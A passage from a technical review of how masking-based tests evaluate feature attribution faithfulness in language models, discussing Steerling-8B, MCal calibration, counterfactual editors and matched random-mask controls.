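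To meet the validity condition, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns to restore masked tokens rather than only predicting the next token. Training divides each text into blocks and randomly draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each one, so the training data includes many mixtures of intact and missing text. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

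This is good evidence that developers can train a usable language model with a meaningful mask token, but weaker evidence about attributions to the prompt. The report's four interpretability metrics all assess another part of the model, which links its predictions to a library of over 33,000 named concepts.

Steerling-8B's attribution method is also open to question, because it relies on inputs that were absent from training. It uses Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask token's embedding to the real token's embedding. Guide Labs describes this as a path of states the model was trained on, but each token in training was either masked or intact, so the model never received an embedding between the two. By the report's own validity condition, replacing a token outright with the mask token is better supported than the calculation Guide Labs uses.

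### Correcting the outputs of an unchanged model

People who can run a model but not retrain it need another approach. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs on masked inputs. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each answer with and without masking:

bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) · log( p_masked(c) / p_clean(c) )

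Here p_masked(c) and p_clean(c) are the shares of masked and clean inputs for which the model predicts answer c. If masking doesn't change these shares, the bias is zero.

Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the logits z for the possible answers with Wz + b. It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the full input. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate because the bias tends to grow with the share of features removed.

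MCal was tested on medical images, tables and exam questions. For the exam questions, the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and masked words were replaced with the string "UNKWORDS". MCal often reduced the bias from masking more than methods that require retraining. Fine-tuning Llama on masked text still left a bias of 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of exam questions, compared with less than 0.001 for an image classifier retrained on masked brain scans. Training on masked inputs therefore doesn't guarantee a small bias in a language model, at least by this measure.

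The measure is flawed because a model that handles missing information well can still have a high bias. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often on full inputs. With every word masked, it has no evidence for either answer, so always giving the same one is as good a guess as any. Its bias would be log 2, or about 0.69. A bias of zero also doesn't show that individual predictions are sensible, since errors in opposite directions can leave the share of each answer unchanged.

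MCal's training target has a similar problem. If masking removes the decisive evidence, the prediction should change, but MCal is trained to restore the original one. This also weakens the evidence that MCal improves explanations. LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores on brain scans after the correction, but a correction that preserves the original prediction will tend to improve sufficiency whichever features remain. A comparison with random rankings on the corrected model would show how much of the gain comes from better attributions.

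In some cases the correction can't change a ranking. With two possible answers and a correction based only on their log-odds, every masked score v becomes a·v + c. If a is positive and every sample gets the same correction, leave-one-out ranks the phrases as before. Sridhar and colleagues show that a simple adjustment can remove a general shift towards one answer, but an artefact that affects some phrases more than others needs a different remedy.

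### Replacing phrases with fluent text

Another option is to fill the gaps with natural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use a second language model, the editor, to write the replacements. They train it on sentences with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, giving it each sentence's label and asking it to restore the original. The test then works as follows:

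1. Mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest.
2. Give the editor the masked sentence and the label that the tested model considered second most likely.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps, and check whether the tested model now predicts that label.
4. If not, mask another 10% and try again, stopping at 50%.

A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens to change the prediction.

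The researchers first used Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model, to compare how natural the altered sentences were. They counted a sentence as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original film-review sentences. These are the rates for tokens chosen with an erasure method similar to leave-one-out.

| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews |
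|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| Mask token | 93.3% | 0.5% |
| Deletion | 32.8% | 2.3% |
| Text from a GPT-J-6B editor | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Text from a Pythia-2.8B editor | 1.3% | 0.9% |

The first column is hard to reconcile with Qin and colleagues' claim that unknown-word tokens avoid out-of-distribution artefacts, although they studied other models. But the column doesn't measure how far these tokens distort the model's answers. An unknown-word token is almost by definition an unlikely next token, so a sentence with several of them will look unlikely even if the model handles it sensibly.

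Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the second column as a sign that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to altered inputs. It could also mean that a model fine-tuned to output labels is no longer a good measure of how natural a text is. By definition, about 1% of the original sentences count as out of distribution, so it is odd that the rate for sentences with mask tokens is only half that.

The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked before the fine-tuned model's prediction changed or the test reached its 50% limit. It covers 200 examples per dataset, with the smallest editor.

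| Method | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | AG-News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length (sum of absolute values) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Erasure calculates its attributions by replacing tokens with zeros, but this test replaces them with fluent text. Erasure still clearly beats random selection on both sets of film reviews, so its success there can't come only from sharing a mask with the test. Kernel SHAP also uses masking but does no better than random selection, so masking doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. On news topics, the test barely separates the methods.

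Replacing a phrase with fluent text can add new meaning. Suppose a review says "It was a good film last night", and an attribution method wrongly selects "last night". The editor could turn the review into "It was a good film to avoid". The prediction would change, and the test would count this in the method's favour even though "last night" had no influence on the original prediction. Because the editor is meant to produce a particular label, the result depends partly on how well it does so and on where the sentence has room for a persuasive phrase. The test is useful for finding which words to rewrite to change a prediction, but those may not be the words that produced it.

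### Stored knowledge, refusals and random controls

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that masking is an unreliable test of faithfulness for large language models, even apart from the problem of strange tokens. This position paper is about the explanations models write for their own answers, but its argument also applies to attributions. It presents no new experiments.

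Herrewijnen and colleagues are concerned that a model may ignore the text and answer from knowledge stored in its weights. Models can still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment-bearing words have been removed, and can answer questions that lack the necessary information. A model may also refuse a masked prompt, particularly one that reads unnaturally. Fluent replacements written by a language model don't fully solve this, because they may contain patterns that another model responds to. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that small changes such as removing a comma can change an answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

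The choice of score can address part of this problem. Re-scoring the original answer avoids the random variation of generating a new one. The log-odds can also fall a long way while the predicted label stays the same, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that the model didn't use the masked words.

Matched random masking deals with another part. For each set S that an attribution ranks highly, the researcher masks random sets R with the same number of phrases, similar lengths and similar positions, using the same stand-in. Subtracting the average fall for the random sets gives

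[C(S) − average C(R)] + [A(S) − average A(R)]

If the strangeness of the input depends only on how much text is missing and roughly where, the second bracket is close to zero. The same applies to refusals that any damaged prompt would cause and to general sensitivity to small edits. What remains shows whether the selected phrases matter more than comparable ones, but not how much they matter in absolute terms.

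The second bracket isn't always zero. Masking a verb may make a sentence much stranger than masking an adjective of the same length, so the random sets should also match word types where possible. The control also can't fix a test in which the mask itself has too large an effect. When random explanations changed ResNet-50's predictions as quickly as LIME's did, the comparison exposed the problem but couldn't show which explanation was right.

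Refusals need separate treatment when they depend on which words are masked. A model may refuse a medical question because masking a drug's name removed information needed to answer it, or because masking a different word made the question look dangerous and triggered the model's safety training. Both kinds of refusal lower the score of the original answer, and random masks won't reliably reproduce either. Researchers therefore need to generate and read some responses to the masked prompts, even when the attribution itself uses only scores.

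Random masking doesn't account for the model's stored knowledge, which the researcher can't mask. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital of France. The score hardly changes whether the researcher masks that sentence or anything else of the same length. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have used it when it was present and answered from stored knowledge when it was masked.

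A better test in this case is to change the fact so that memory alone wouldn't give the prompt's answer, such as by asking about an invented country or stating that the capital of France is Lyon. If the answer follows the text, the model can use the prompt for this kind of question. But a false statement may draw more attention than a true one, so this result doesn't show whether the model used the original sentence.
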